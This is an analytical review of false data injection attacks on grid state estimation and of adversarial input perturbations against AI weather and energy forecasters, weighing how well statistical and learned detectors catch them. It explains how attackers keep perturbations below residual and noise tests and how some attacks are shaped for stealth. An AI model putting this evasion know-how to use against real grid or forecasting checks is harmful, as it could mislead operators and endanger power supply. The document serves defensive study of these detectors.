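Grid operators check meter readings using a procedure called state estimation. Meters cover only part of the network and are slightly inaccurate, so operators calculate the state of the whole network that best fits all the readings. If even the best fit is poor, at least one reading is probably wrong.

In the simplest version, the relation between state and readings is linear:

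z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state and e is the measurement error. The state usually consists of the voltage angles at the network's junctions, which determine how power flows between them. The matrix H describes what each meter would read for a given state. It depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

The operator chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the sum of squared differences between actual and expected readings as small as possible. If all meters are equally accurate, the solution is

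x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The remaining differences form the residual, r = z − Hx̂. The operator raises an alarm if the length of r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold.

In a simple example, two meters measure the flows on separate lines, and a third measures their sum. The two flows are the unknown state. The meters are perfectly accurate, and the true flows are 40 and 60 MW.

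| | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Sum meter | Estimated flows | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 and 60 | 0 |
| Add 3 to the sum alone | 40 | 60 | 103 | 41 and 61 | 1.73 |
| Add 1, 2 and 3 | 41 | 62 | 103 | 41 and 62 | 0 |

In the second row, the readings are inconsistent by 3 MW. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly, so the estimated flows are 41 and 61 and their sum is 102. Each meter then differs from its expected reading by 1 MW, and the length of the residual is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73. An alarm threshold of 1 would catch the change, but an operator could not tell from the residual which meter was false, because all three differ by the same amount.

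In the third row, the attacker changes all three meters, and the contradiction disappears because the readings now match a different but possible state of the grid.

### Why a false state can leave no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same thing can happen in any grid that uses this test. Let the attacker pick an error c to introduce into the estimated state, and add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

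(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ multiplied by H leaves c unchanged. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The attack does not change the residual, so the chance of an alarm stays the same even though the estimate is wrong by c. In the three-meter example, c is (1, 2) and Hc is (1, 2, 3).

Liu, Ning and Reiter explain that existing methods relied on the assumption that bad readings make the squared differences larger. This usually holds for faults, because a broken meter is unlikely to be wrong by exactly the amount that matches the errors of the other meters.

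A false change of the form Hc leaves no residual, whatever its size. Adding (10, 20, 30) to the readings leaves none either. By contrast, a false temperature reading has to stay within 7.5 °C of the forecast to pass ECMWF's check. Only a separate check, such as a limit on what each line can carry, would stop a very large change of the form Hc.

More generally, if m readings are enough to determine all n unknowns, error-free readings must satisfy m − n independent relations. The three-meter grid has three readings and two unknowns, so it has one such relation: the two flows must add up to the metered sum. The residual test checks only that relation. Any validity check can catch only changes that break a relation it tests. For example, a conservation rule for crowds accepts an invented crowd whose arrivals and departures balance.

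The attacker must know enough about H to calculate Hc, and must control every meter whose reading has to change. The proof uses a linear model, but the full nonlinear equations for alternating current offer little protection, according to *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2017). An attacker can use those equations to calculate what the meters would read in the false state, then submit those values.

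An attacker can also benefit from setting off an alarm. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) describes an attack designed to fail the residual test. Suppose three meters measure the same flow of 100 MW, and an attacker changes two of the readings to 110 MW. The readings now conflict, so the operator's software removes the fewest readings needed to restore agreement. It therefore discards the one correct reading and keeps the two false ones.

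### How false readings reach a load forecast

Grid operators use state estimation to work out how much power each part of the grid is drawing, and utilities forecast demand from such figures. Kundur's lecture slides, *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, include a control-centre diagram that shows load forecasting alongside state estimation.

An undetected attack of the form Hc can make demand appear to move from one place to another. In the attacks that *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* studies, the apparent shift is between substations in the affected area, and total load stays the same. For example, two substations that draw 300 and 200 MW might appear to draw 270 and 230.

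The effect on a forecast depends on which figures the predictor uses. If it forecasts demand at each substation from the estimated loads, its input window contains one value that is 10% too low and another that is 15% too high. If it uses only the total for the area, it still receives the correct 500 MW. The residual test does not protect a predictor that takes its data straight from customers' smart meters, because those data bypass state estimation.

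CaV-detect's consistency test would not help either, because the false estimates stay the same in every later input window.

### Protecting meters and changing the relations

One defense against the attack Liu, Ning and Reiter described is to make some meters tamper-proof. In the three-meter grid, at least two meters must be protected. If only the sum meter is protected, an attacker can add 1 MW to the first flow reading and subtract 1 MW from the second, and the sum stays correct. If two meters are protected, any change to the third makes the readings inconsistent.

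*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) proves that, in general, protecting a set of basic measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set contains enough independent readings to determine the grid's whole state by itself. A large grid may have hundreds or thousands of unknowns, so protecting a full set can be expensive.

Later work therefore looks for where best to spend money on protection. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) gives a fast method for choosing which meters to protect and a similar one for placing secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. It reports benefits in simulations on standard test grids. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) object that most earlier studies treat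 a protected meter as perfectly safe. In their model, whether an attacker can compromise a meter depends on how much the defender has spent on it, and they look for the cheapest defence.

Bi and Zhang (2014) propose another approach, which is to deny the attacker knowledge of H by keeping the exact reactances of some lines secret. Reactance affects how power divides between alternative routes. Suppose two parallel lines connect the same two points. An attacker who believes their reactances are equal would naturally add 5 MW to both readings. But if the second line has twice the reactance of the first, the first carries twice as much power, and adding 5 MW to both readings leaves a residual of about 2.24.

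Changing the grid's configuration could also help. If the operator doubles the second line's reactance after the attacker has calculated the false readings, those readings no longer fit. This protection lasts only until the attacker learns the new values, and an attacker who can read both meters could soon work out the 2-to-1 ratio. Neither secrecy nor reconfiguration would help in the three-meter grid, because its readings are related only by addition.

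Operators can also check the estimated state for abrupt differences between connected points in the network. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) uses filters to pick out these differences, which can appear even when a false state leaves the residual unchanged. The detector also uses the locations of secured sensors. In simulations, this raised the probability of detection by up to 30% compared with earlier detectors of the same kind, at the same false rejection rate. An attacker who can choose a false state that varies smoothly across the grid would avoid the abrupt differences, but the secured sensors would still limit which false states were possible.

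## Can a statistical test tell a small perturbation from ordinary noise?

Physical checks catch changes that break a known relation or leave a reading far from the forecast or from neighbouring readings. An attacker can try to evade these checks by keeping every change smaller than ordinary measurement error. No single reading then looks wrong, but a defender can still test whether the input window as a whole contains more noise than usual, or an unusual kind of noise.

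Imgrund and colleagues examined whether a statistical test could tell their attack on GenCast, Google's AI weather model, from ordinary noise, and concluded that detection is not viable. Their result is convincing for the one test they tried, which measures the total amount of noise. A test that measures how the noise is arranged can use more information.

### The attack on GenCast

GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a forecast, guided by the two most recent weather states. It then treats that forecast as the latest state and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. Because the starting numbers are random, each run gives a slightly different forecast, and an attacker has to shift the forecast despite that randomness.

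Using weather data from 2022, Imgrund and colleagues tried to produce false extremes of wind, temperature and rain at 100 locations. They capped the perturbation at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the error of the short forecast that weather centres start from. ECMWF puts that standard deviation at 1.5 °C for temperature near the ground, so the cap would be about 0.004 °C.

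The cap seems to apply to each variable across the whole map, so an attacker could change some places more than others. Suppose the map has 65,000 cells, about one per degree of latitude and longitude. Putting all of the allowed temperature change into a single cell would shift that cell's temperature by 0.0025 × √65,000, or 0.64 standard deviations. That is about 1 °C, far below the 7.5 °C at which ECMWF rejects a station's reading. The changes to each variable must also average to zero, so comparing the map's average with its usual value would not reveal them.

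On a conference poster, Imgrund and colleagues claim that "a single satellite can reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast". They illustrate the attack with a false destination for Hurricane Katrina.

### Measuring the total noise

The test they tried is a chi-square test of variance. Suppose a defender could see the error e in each number of the input, and knew the standard deviation σ that such errors normally have. The defender divides each error by σ, squares it and adds up the results:

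χ² = sum of (e / σ)²

If N independent errors are normally distributed around zero, and each is squared and divided by its variance, the total is N on average, with a standard deviation of √(2N). Extra noise makes the total larger, so the defender flags the input if the total is higher than chance would normally produce.

Imgrund and colleagues assume that the natural noise is constant and that the defender knows it exactly. These assumptions favor the defender. In practice, nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere, so a defender can only compare the input with another estimate, which has its own errors.

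Even so, the test flagged only 3.07% of the attacks on wind, 2.96% of those on temperature and 0.20% of those on rain, a false acceptance rate (FAR) of at least 96.9%. The same test flagged between 46% and more than 99.99% of attacks made with two earlier methods. Each rate is for the smallest amount of noise with which the method achieved its aim. The earlier methods were easier to catch because they needed more noise.

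The total variance is a weak signal of a small perturbation. With about 5 million independent values, the measured variance of clean noise differs from its true value by about √(2 / 5,000,000), or 0.06%, by chance. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.25% of the natural noise increases the variance by a fraction of 0.0025², or 0.0006%, which is a hundredth of the chance variation.

Collecting more data would hardly help. If the attacker kept up the same attack, the defender would need about 92,000 independent input windows before the increase reached three standard deviations. At two windows a day, that would take 126 years.

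The defender would also need to know the size of the natural noise with impossible precision. The attack raises the variance by 0.0006%, which raises the standard deviation by 0.0003%, or about five millionths of a degree if the standard deviation is 1.5 °C. Real errors change with the weather and with the number of reports that arrive. If their standard deviation rose by 1% on a stormy day, their variance would rise by about 2%, thousands of times more than the attack adds.

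### What a detection rate of 0.20% means

These detection rates are hard to interpret because Imgrund and colleagues do not state the test's false rejection rate, often called its significance level.

If the test looks for extra noise, its FRR must have been about 0.20% or less, because it flagged only 0.20% of the rain attacks and adding an unrelated perturbation can only make a flag more likely. At an FRR of 5%, which many researchers use, it would flag clean data 25 times as often as it flagged the rain attacks. At 0.20%, the test could not tell the rain attacks from clean data. It would flag the wind and temperature attacks about 15 times as often as clean data, but would still miss 97% of them.

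That difference is puzzling. If the perturbation adds at most 0.0006% to the variance, it can raise a flag rate of 0.20% only to about 0.21%, for both wind and rain. A flag rate of 3% requires a larger perturbation.

The explanation may lie in what the cap means. The formula on the poster appears to limit the standard deviation of the perturbation itself, but the poster's graphs label the same scale "increase in noise". If the total noise may rise by 0.25%, the perturbation can be much larger, because independent errors partly cancel when they are added. The two readings have very different consequences for a perturbation at the cap:

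| | The perturbation is 0.25% of the natural noise | The total noise rises by 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the perturbation, relative to natural noise | 0.25% | 7.1% |
| Rise in total variance | 0.0006% | 0.5% |
| Rise compared with chance variation | 0.01 standard deviations | 7.9 standard deviations |

The second reading fits the published rates better. At an FRR of 0.20%, the test would flag about 3% of attacks that raised the total noise by 0.03%, which is well within the cap. But it would catch almost every attack that used the full cap, as long as the defender knew the natural noise exactly.

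The rates also look like calculated probabilities rather than simple counts. With one attack on each of 100 locations, a count could give only whole percentages, not 3.07% or a figure between 99.99% and 100%.

Under either reading, the total would still be of little use as a test in practice. If the natural noise varies by even 1% from day to day, that variation would hide a rise of 0.25%.

### Looking for a pattern in the noise

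The chi-square test discards most of the information in the input. Shuffling the standardised errors between places and variables would not change its result. But an adversarial perturbation has a particular pattern, because its changes all push the forecast in the same direction.

Detection is easiest if the defender knows that pattern in advance. The defender could then multiply each error by the corresponding value of the pattern and add up the products. Random errors mostly cancel in this sum, while the attacker's changes all add to it. For 5 million independent values and a perturbation of 0.25% of the natural noise, the sum shifts by 0.0025 × √5,000,000, or 5.6 standard deviations. The same perturbation shifts the total variance by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

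No defender knows the exact pattern, but one with a list of likely patterns could test them all. The threshold would have to be higher to limit false alarms from chance matches. With a million candidate patterns and a 1% chance of any false alarm, it would be about 5.6 standard deviations, and the defender would still catch about half the attacks whose pattern was on the list. The list would be hard to make, because the defender would probably have to compute attacks on the predictor for many targets and for that day's weather. That requires the predictor's weights, so the check would not be model-agnostic. The calculation still assumes, generously, that the defender can see the errors. But it shows that a test for specific patterns can detect a perturbation that a test of total size would miss.

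A simpler kind of test requires only knowledge of how natural errors are related, not a list of attacks. If a weather estimate is too warm in one cell, it is usually too warm in the next cell too. Suppose the errors in two neighbouring cells each have a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.99. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of only 0.14 °C. If an attacker raises one cell by 0.2 °C and lowers the other by 0.2 °C, neither change is unusual, but the difference shifts by 0.4 °C, or 2.8 standard deviations. If the attacker raises both cells by 0.2 °C, the difference stays the same, so this test cannot detect the change.

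The same reasoning applies to different variables in one place, such as temperatures at two heights. Imgrund and colleagues tried neither kind of test, so their conclusion that detection is not viable is stronger than their evidence supports. The effectiveness of such tests against their attack depends on whether its perturbations follow the natural relations between errors, which total variance doesn't measure.

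### Attacks that are meant to look realistic

Two other studies of weather models treat the arrangement of the changes as part of an attack's stealth. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) sets three goals for an attacker: the forecast should reach the false value at the chosen place without changing elsewhere, the altered input should stay close to the original, and it should keep the original's correlations in space and time.

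For correlation in space they use Moran's I, a number that is high when nearby places have similar values. It is calculated as

I = (n / W) × [sum of wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)] / [sum of (xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here n is the number of places, x̄ is their average value, wᵢⱼ is the weight given to a pair of places, and W is the sum of all the weights. Deng and colleagues weight each pair by the inverse of the distance between them. The example below is simpler and counts only adjacent cells, in a row of four temperatures:

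| Temperatures | Change to each cell | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 16 | none | 0.33 |
| 9, 13, 13, 17 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 |
| 11, 11, 15, 15 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0.33 |

The first alteration removes the correlation completely, while the second reverses every change and leaves Moran's I the same. A test based on a single summary statistic can therefore detect one perturbation and miss another of the same size.

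Deng and colleagues compared three earlier attacks on a model that forecasts temperature at 1,320 points across North America. All three changed the average Moran's I of the inputs, and two also clearly changed the correlation between successive days. This is the best evidence in these studies that a test of spatial pattern could detect an attack. But the study compared altered maps with their originals, and a defender has only the altered map. Moran's I would work as a check only if the operator knew how much it varies between ordinary days and the attack moved it outside that range.

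Their own attack, FABLE, splits the input into coarse components, such as a broad warm region, and fine ones, such as a difference between two adjacent cells. It makes larger changes to the fine components. They prove for a single series that, under certain conditions, changes to the fine component have a smaller worst-case effect on correlation in time. However, the version of FABLE that kept the inputs closest to the originals was also the least accurate at producing the intended forecast.

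A defender could measure the fine component separately. Suppose it normally accounts for 1% of the variation in a map. A perturbation that lies entirely in the fine component and raises the total variation by 0.1% would raise the variation in that component by 10%. Deng and colleagues chose the fine component because changing it affects overall correlations less, but that choice could make the attack easier to detect with a test of that component alone.

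Arif, Chen and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *Forecasting Fails* (2025). Their attack, WAAPO, favours smooth changes, because without a smoothness requirement the altered region showed up as a visible patch. It also penalises unrealistic values and can restrict the changes to one variable or region. They tested it on FourCastNet, an AI weather model with 20 variables, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

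Arif and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible and physically valid, but they ran no detector. They support the claim by comparing the overall size of each perturbation with that of random noise, to which FourCastNet is known to be insensitive. The ratio of perturbation to noise was 0.565 for an attack on near-surface temperature alone and 0.105 for one confined to a region of South America.

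These ratios understate the size of the attacks in the variables and cells they change. The random noise affects all 20 variables, while the first attack changes only temperature. Overall size is the square root of the sum of squares, so the first attack's changes to temperature are 0.565 × √20, or about 2.5, times as large as the noise in temperature. The second attack changes temperature in only 60,000 of about 1.04 million cells, and its changes there are about twice as large as the noise.

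The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average size of the temperature change in the first attack is about 0.76. Arif and colleagues do not give the unit. If the data were standardised, as is usual for such networks, the average change would be about 16 °C, based on the standard deviation of 21 °C that Deng and colleagues give for ERA5's near-surface temperature on a coarser grid. No weather service would overlook a change that large. If the unit is degrees, the average change would be 0.76 °C, which could pass as an ordinary error.

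Changing only the temperature is also a doubtful way to hide an attack. Arif and colleagues note that near-surface temperature is correlated with wind and surface pressure, and they present leaving those variables unchanged as a success. Altering fewer variables does leave fewer places to look for tampering, but a test that compares temperature with the variables it normally moves with would check for this kind of mismatch.

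A defender could therefore miss FABLE by expecting smooth perturbations, or miss WAAPO by testing only fine detail. The two studies suggest testing several scales and several pairs of variables, although each additional test can raise more false alarms.

### Detectors that learn what clean data look like

Instead of choosing the relations to test, an operator can train a detector on past data and let it learn what is normal. There are several common designs:

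- Summary descriptors reduce each input window to a few numbers, such as its average, its roughness and how regularly it repeats. A separate outlier detector then judges whether the combination is unusual. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues cite a 2020 detector of this type by Abdu-Aguye and colleagues.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the clean examples and flags anything outside it.
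- An isolation forest cuts the data at random points and counts how many cuts it takes to separate one example from the rest. Outliers need few.
- A reconstruction detector uses a network that compresses each input and rebuilds it. The network has learned to rebuild ordinary data, so a large difference between the input and the rebuilt version is suspicious.

The isolation forest shows why small perturbations are hard for this family of detectors to catch. Suppose a household's readings lie between 1.0 and 1.2 kW, apart from one of 4 kW. A random cut between 1.0 and 4 kW has a 93% chance of falling above 1.2 kW and isolating the outlier immediately. If an attacker instead changes a reading from 1.10 to 1.15 kW, it stays among the ordinary readings and takes about as many cuts to isolate as they do. A detector that considers several readings together has a better chance, but only if the attack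 produces a combination that is rare in clean data.

In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues compared several detectors. The detectors protected classifiers rather than forecasters. These classifiers decide whether a record shows normal operation or an anomaly such as a malfunction or electricity theft. One dataset describes electric vehicle charging sessions, and the other contains sensor readings from a test rig that imitates a clean room for making computer chips.

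The attackers in this study did not know the classifier's internals, but they had its training and test data. They trained a substitute network, computed perturbations on it and used these against six different classifiers. Meskini and colleagues then measured how well each detector recognised the altered records, using the F1 score:

| Detector | Trained on | F1, vehicle charging | F1, clean room |
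|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Clean data | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Reconstruction error | Clean data | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| Small neural network | Clean and attacked data | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | Clean and attacked data | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how common attacks are, so it cannot replace the two error rates. A check with an FRR of 1% and a FAR of 20% has an F1 of 0.88 if half the inputs are attacked, but only 0.57 if 1% are attacked, as in the invented month of 10,000 windows. A detector that flags every input scores 0.33 when a fifth of the inputs are attacked and 0.67 when half are. The detectors trained only on clean data may therefore have done no better than flagging every record.

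One likely reason is that the "clean" data in this study included anomalies, which the classifiers were built to find. In the charging dataset, the anomalies were ordinary records that earlier researchers had altered at random. A detector trained on such data has to accept many odd-looking records as untampered. A check on a forecaster's inputs has the same difficulty with heatwaves and public holidays, which are unusual but real.

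CatBoost did much better because it was trained on attacked examples. This agrees with the arithmetic for GenCast, where knowing the pattern of a perturbation helped far more than measuring its size. CatBoost also detected types of attack that were not in its training data. When Meskini and colleagues trained it on two attack methods, it scored at least 0.93 on the other two.

However, those other two methods were closely related to the first two. All four follow gradients, and the attackers computed all the perturbations on the same type of substitute network. Many of the perturbations were also large. The attackers used ten strengths from 0.01 to 0.91, and seven were above 0.3. Meskini and colleagues say that attacks above that level are usually no longer considered stealthy. The scores do not show how CatBoost performed on the smallest perturbations alone, the ones that matter for a comparison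 with GenCast.

Meskini and colleagues left out tests that compare the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data. They argue that such tests raise false alarms because sensors drift and conditions change, and that some do not work on a single record. They consider these tests plausible for checking batches of stored data but not for real-time use. A forecaster's input window arrives in real time but contains many readings, so the objection about single records is weaker for forecasting, though the objection about drift still applies.

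### Attacks at volatile moments

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report detection results for an actual forecasting model. Their attack, INTARG, alters the inputs of a network that predicts household electricity use, but only at selected time steps. They compared it with an attack of the same kind that altered a similar share of time steps without regard to timing.

The detector measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how the number of neighbours around an example grows with distance. It needs access to the network's internal representation. If the examples lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, and the dimension is 1. If they fill a flat surface, the number quadruples, and the dimension is 2. The method relies on attacked inputs lying slightly away from where ordinary inputs cluster, which should give them a different LID.

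| Dataset | F1 for attacks at selected moments | F1 for attacks that ignore timing |
|---|---|---|
| One household | 0.02–0.25 | 0.27–0.60 |
| 25 houses in the Austin area (Pecan Street) | 0.20–0.27 | 0.24–0.42 |

The detector did worse against the selective attack in every comparison, but it was not good against the other attack either. If a tenth of the time steps are attacked, flagging every step gives an F1 of 0.18, and several scores in the middle column are hardly better.

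Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say that the detector still caught a large share of the selective attacks but also flagged many clean inputs. That can't be true of the lowest score, 0.018. With a tenth of the steps attacked, a detector with that score must have missed at least 90% of the attacked steps, however many clean inputs it flagged. The detector was also erratic. For one type of attack on the single household, its score against the version that ignored timing fell from 0.369 to 0.274 when the perturbation tripled in size, although larger perturbations should be easier to detect.

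The selective attack may have been harder to detect because of its timing. Its rule triggers an attack when the forecaster's prediction interval, the predicted range for the next value, is wider than usual. A wide interval normally means that the forecast is less certain, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments when the forecaster is confident. Many of the attacks fell in periods of peak demand, when clean readings also vary a great deal.

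If this explanation is right, the attack exploits variation in the level of natural noise, which the chi-square test for GenCast assumed was constant. A defender could set a higher threshold for volatile periods so that ordinary peaks in demand don't cause alarms, but that would also allow larger perturbations at the times this attacker prefers.

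## Can a check use the predictor's own forecasts without looking inside it?

A single forecast seldom shows whether someone tampered with its input window. Comparing several forecasts made from different parts of the same window can show more, because they ought to agree. Ma and colleagues used this idea in length independence-based detection (ILID), a check designed to protect time-series foundation models that forecast energy data.

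### One window, two extra forecasts

In one experiment, the predictor was TimeGPT and the data were hourly oil temperatures from electricity transformers in China, a dataset called ETTh2. The input window held 480 readings, or 20 days. The check works as follows:

1. Split the window into two subsamples, one with the readings from hours 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 479, and the other with those from hours 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 480.
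2. Send each subsample of 240 readings to the predictor as if it were a complete series.
3. Measure how similar the two forecasts are.
4. Flag the window if the similarity is below 0.915.

The measure is Pearson similarity, the ordinary correlation coefficient. For forecasts a and b, with averages ā and b̄, it is

r = [sum of (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)] / √[sum of (aᵢ − ā)² × sum of (bᵢ − b̄)²]

It is 1 when the two forecasts rise and fall in exact proportion. Some invented forecasts with four values each show what it measures:

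| Forecast from odd hours | Forecast from even hours | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 12 | 11, 13, 15, 13 | 1.00 | Accepted |
| 10, 12, 14, 12 | 20, 24, 28, 24 | 1.00 | Accepted |
| 10, 12, 14, 12 | 10, 13, 14, 11 | 0.89 | Flagged |

Pearson similarity compares only the shapes of the forecasts. The check accepts the second pair, although one forecast is twice the other, and flags the third, where no two values differ by more than 1.

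Ma and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the first 66 of their 132 clean windows. They set it at the second-lowest similarity among these, 0.915, so that one of the 66 would fail. On the other 66 windows, the check flagged one clean window and accepted two attacked ones, for a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1.5% and a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 3.0%.

An operator can also keep every third or every fourth reading, which gives three or four subsamples. The score is then the average similarity over all pairs of forecasts, with three pairs for three subsamples and six pairs for four.

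### Where the idea comes from

In image classification, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had already compared a classifier's prediction for a picture with its predictions for simplified copies, which had fewer colours or less fine detail. It rejected the picture if the predictions differed too much. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported detecting the best known attacks at the time with 98.80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.50% on small photographs. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) described altered images that received the same label with and without squeezing and kept the difference between predictions below the rejection threshold. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) got past the detector just by making existing attacks stronger. By the time of a 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples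 in Modern Machine Learning*, the method's detection results held only for attackers who were unaware of it.

ILID differs in comparing the forecasts from the subsamples with each other, rather than with the forecast from the full window. Ma and colleagues expect random subsampling to hinder an attacker who knows the check.

### What Ma and colleagues tested

They tested three predictors. TimeGPT is a commercial service, TimesFM is Google's public model, and TimeLLM adapts a language model trained on text. Besides ETTh2, they used hourly electricity consumption in Northern Illinois and in Romania.

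The main attack was directional gradient approximation (DGA), a black-box method from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. The attacker knows neither the training data nor the true future values. Before testing the check, Ma and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked. It raised the predictors' average absolute error by 16% to 175%.

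| Predictor | Dataset | Readings in window | Subsamples | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | ETTh2 | 480 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0–4.5% | 0–3.0% |
| TimeGPT | Romania | 720 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0% | 3.7–7.3% |
| TimeGPT | Northern Illinois | 480 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0.7–5.2% | 0.7–4.5% |
| TimeLLM | ETTh2 | 168 | 3 | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| TimeLLM | Romania | 720 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| TimeLLM | Northern Illinois | 720 | 4 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
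| TimesFM | ETTh2 | 256 | 3 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| TimesFM | Romania | 256 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| TimesFM | Northern Illinois | 256 | 3 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The FAR ranged from 0 to 8.7% and the FRR from 0 to 7.2%, although each rate was calculated from only 66 to 134 windows. The worst results came from the shortest subsamples, which had 56 readings each. In a further test on exchange rates between the US and Australian dollars, the FAR and FRR were both 2.9%.

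Ma and colleagues also ran three white-box attacks on TimesFM, using the Northern Illinois data. All three raised the average error more than DGA did. The error was 0.257 on clean data, 0.425 under DGA, 0.534 under FGSM, 0.651 under BIM and 0.665 under PGD. ILID detected every window attacked with FGSM or BIM and missed 1% of those attacked with PGD.

The attacks were fairly large. Ma and colleagues give the perturbation scale as 0.2 without a unit, but their error figures suggest that the unit is standard deviations. Dividing the mean squared error by the share of variance that the forecast fails to explain gives the variance of the series. For TimeGPT on ETTh2, this is 0.128 / 0.129, or almost exactly 1. The data were therefore probably standardised, and the attacker could move each reading by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

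Liu and colleagues set their budget at 2% of each dataset's mean, which they considered a good balance between stealth and damage. If a region's demand averages 10,000 MW with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, their attacker could change each reading by up to 200 MW, while the attacker in the ILID tests could change it by up to 400 MW. DGA raised TimeGPT's average error on ETTh2 by 5% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, compared with 28% in the ILID tests.

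Budget size may not explain the whole gap, because Liu and colleagues used windows of 96 readings instead of 480. Longer windows give an attacker more readings to change. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings multiplied the error under a PGD attack by more than seven. Nobody has reported how ILID performs at the smaller budget.

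### Why agreement should fall under attack

Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker fits the perturbation to the full window, so it does not work reliably on shorter ones. The attack chooses each change for its effect on the forecast, and removing every second reading alters those effects. A reading ten steps from the end of the window moves to five steps from the end, where increasing it may raise the forecast instead of lowering it.

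This explains why the subsamples may avoid the error the attacker intended, but not why their forecasts should disagree. The two forecasts would agree if the perturbation lost all its effect, since both would be roughly the clean forecast, and also if it kept its full effect, since both would be the same false forecast. They disagree only when the perturbation keeps part of its effect and that part pushes them in different directions.

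Random noise could also set off ILID. Ma and colleagues report no test with random noise of equal size, so it isn't clear whether ILID detects the attack's design or just a noisy window. The doubt is greater for DGA, because the attack estimates its direction from the predictor's response to a small random signal, and some of that randomness probably remains in the perturbation. Liu and colleagues did compare DGA with noise of equal size and found that DGA usually harmed the forecasts more. Running ILID on the same noise would settle this, and if noise alone sets off the check, a faulty meter will too.

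Comparing the subsample forecasts with the full forecast would test the argument more directly, because the full forecast is the one the attack was built to change. The operator needs that forecast anyway, so the comparison would require no extra query.

The attacker's aim also matters. DGA is designed to make the forecast resemble random noise. The white-box attacks in the ILID tests pushed it towards zero, which is the average level if the data are standardised. A forecast changed in either way loses the daily rise and fall that Pearson similarity measures. Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models and steered the forecasts towards scaled, flipped or drifting copies of the original. They found these changes easier to achieve than changing a few selected hours.

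Scaling is the difficult case for ILID. If an attack raises one subsample's forecast by 10% and the other's by 30%, their shapes don't change, so their Pearson similarity doesn't either.

A distance-based measure would register the difference. Ma and colleagues tested Euclidean and Manhattan distance on TimesFM and the Northern Illinois data, with odd and even halves. Both gave an FAR of 1.0% and an FRR of 0%, compared with 6.8% and 1.0% for Pearson similarity. Distance therefore did better in this test, missing about one attacked window in 100 instead of about seven, although Ma and colleagues conclude that ILID does not depend on the choice of measure.

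### When the forecasts from a clean window disagree

The forecasts from the two subsamples cover different hours. The subsample ending at hour 479 yields forecasts for hours 481, 483 and 485, while the one ending at hour 480 yields forecasts for hours 482, 484 and 486. Ma and colleagues don't describe a step for aligning the forecasts, and without one even a perfect predictor would score less than 1.

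For a smooth cycle that repeats every P hours, two perfect forecasts d hours apart have a similarity of cos(2πd / P). With d = 1, that is 0.97 for a daily cycle, 0.87 for a 12-hour cycle and 0.50 for a 6-hour cycle. A series whose only pattern is equal peaks every morning and evening would therefore fail the 0.915 threshold on every clean window. With four subsamples, some forecasts are three hours apart, and their similarity falls to 0.71 for a daily cycle and zero for a 12-hour cycle.

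Calibrating on clean data lowers the threshold, which hides the problem. On ETTh2 the threshold fell from 0.915 with two subsamples to 0.885 with three and 0.787 with four. On the Romanian data it fell from 0.887 to 0.770 and then 0.692. On the Northern Illinois data it fell from 0.924 to 0.856 but then rose to 0.894, so the offset can't be the only influence. An operator could remove the offset by interpolating both forecasts to the same hours before comparing them.

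Fast cycles cause a different problem, because readings two hours apart cannot represent a cycle shorter than four hours. Suppose a factory furnace makes demand alternate between 10 and 14 MW from one hour to the next. Splitting the odd hours from the even hours then puts all the 10 MW readings in one series and all the 14 MW readings in the other. Both forecasts will be nearly flat, so their similarity will depend on tiny fluctuations. If the furnace was running during calibration, the threshold will be too low to catch much tampering. If it starts afterwards, the check may flag many windows of clean data.

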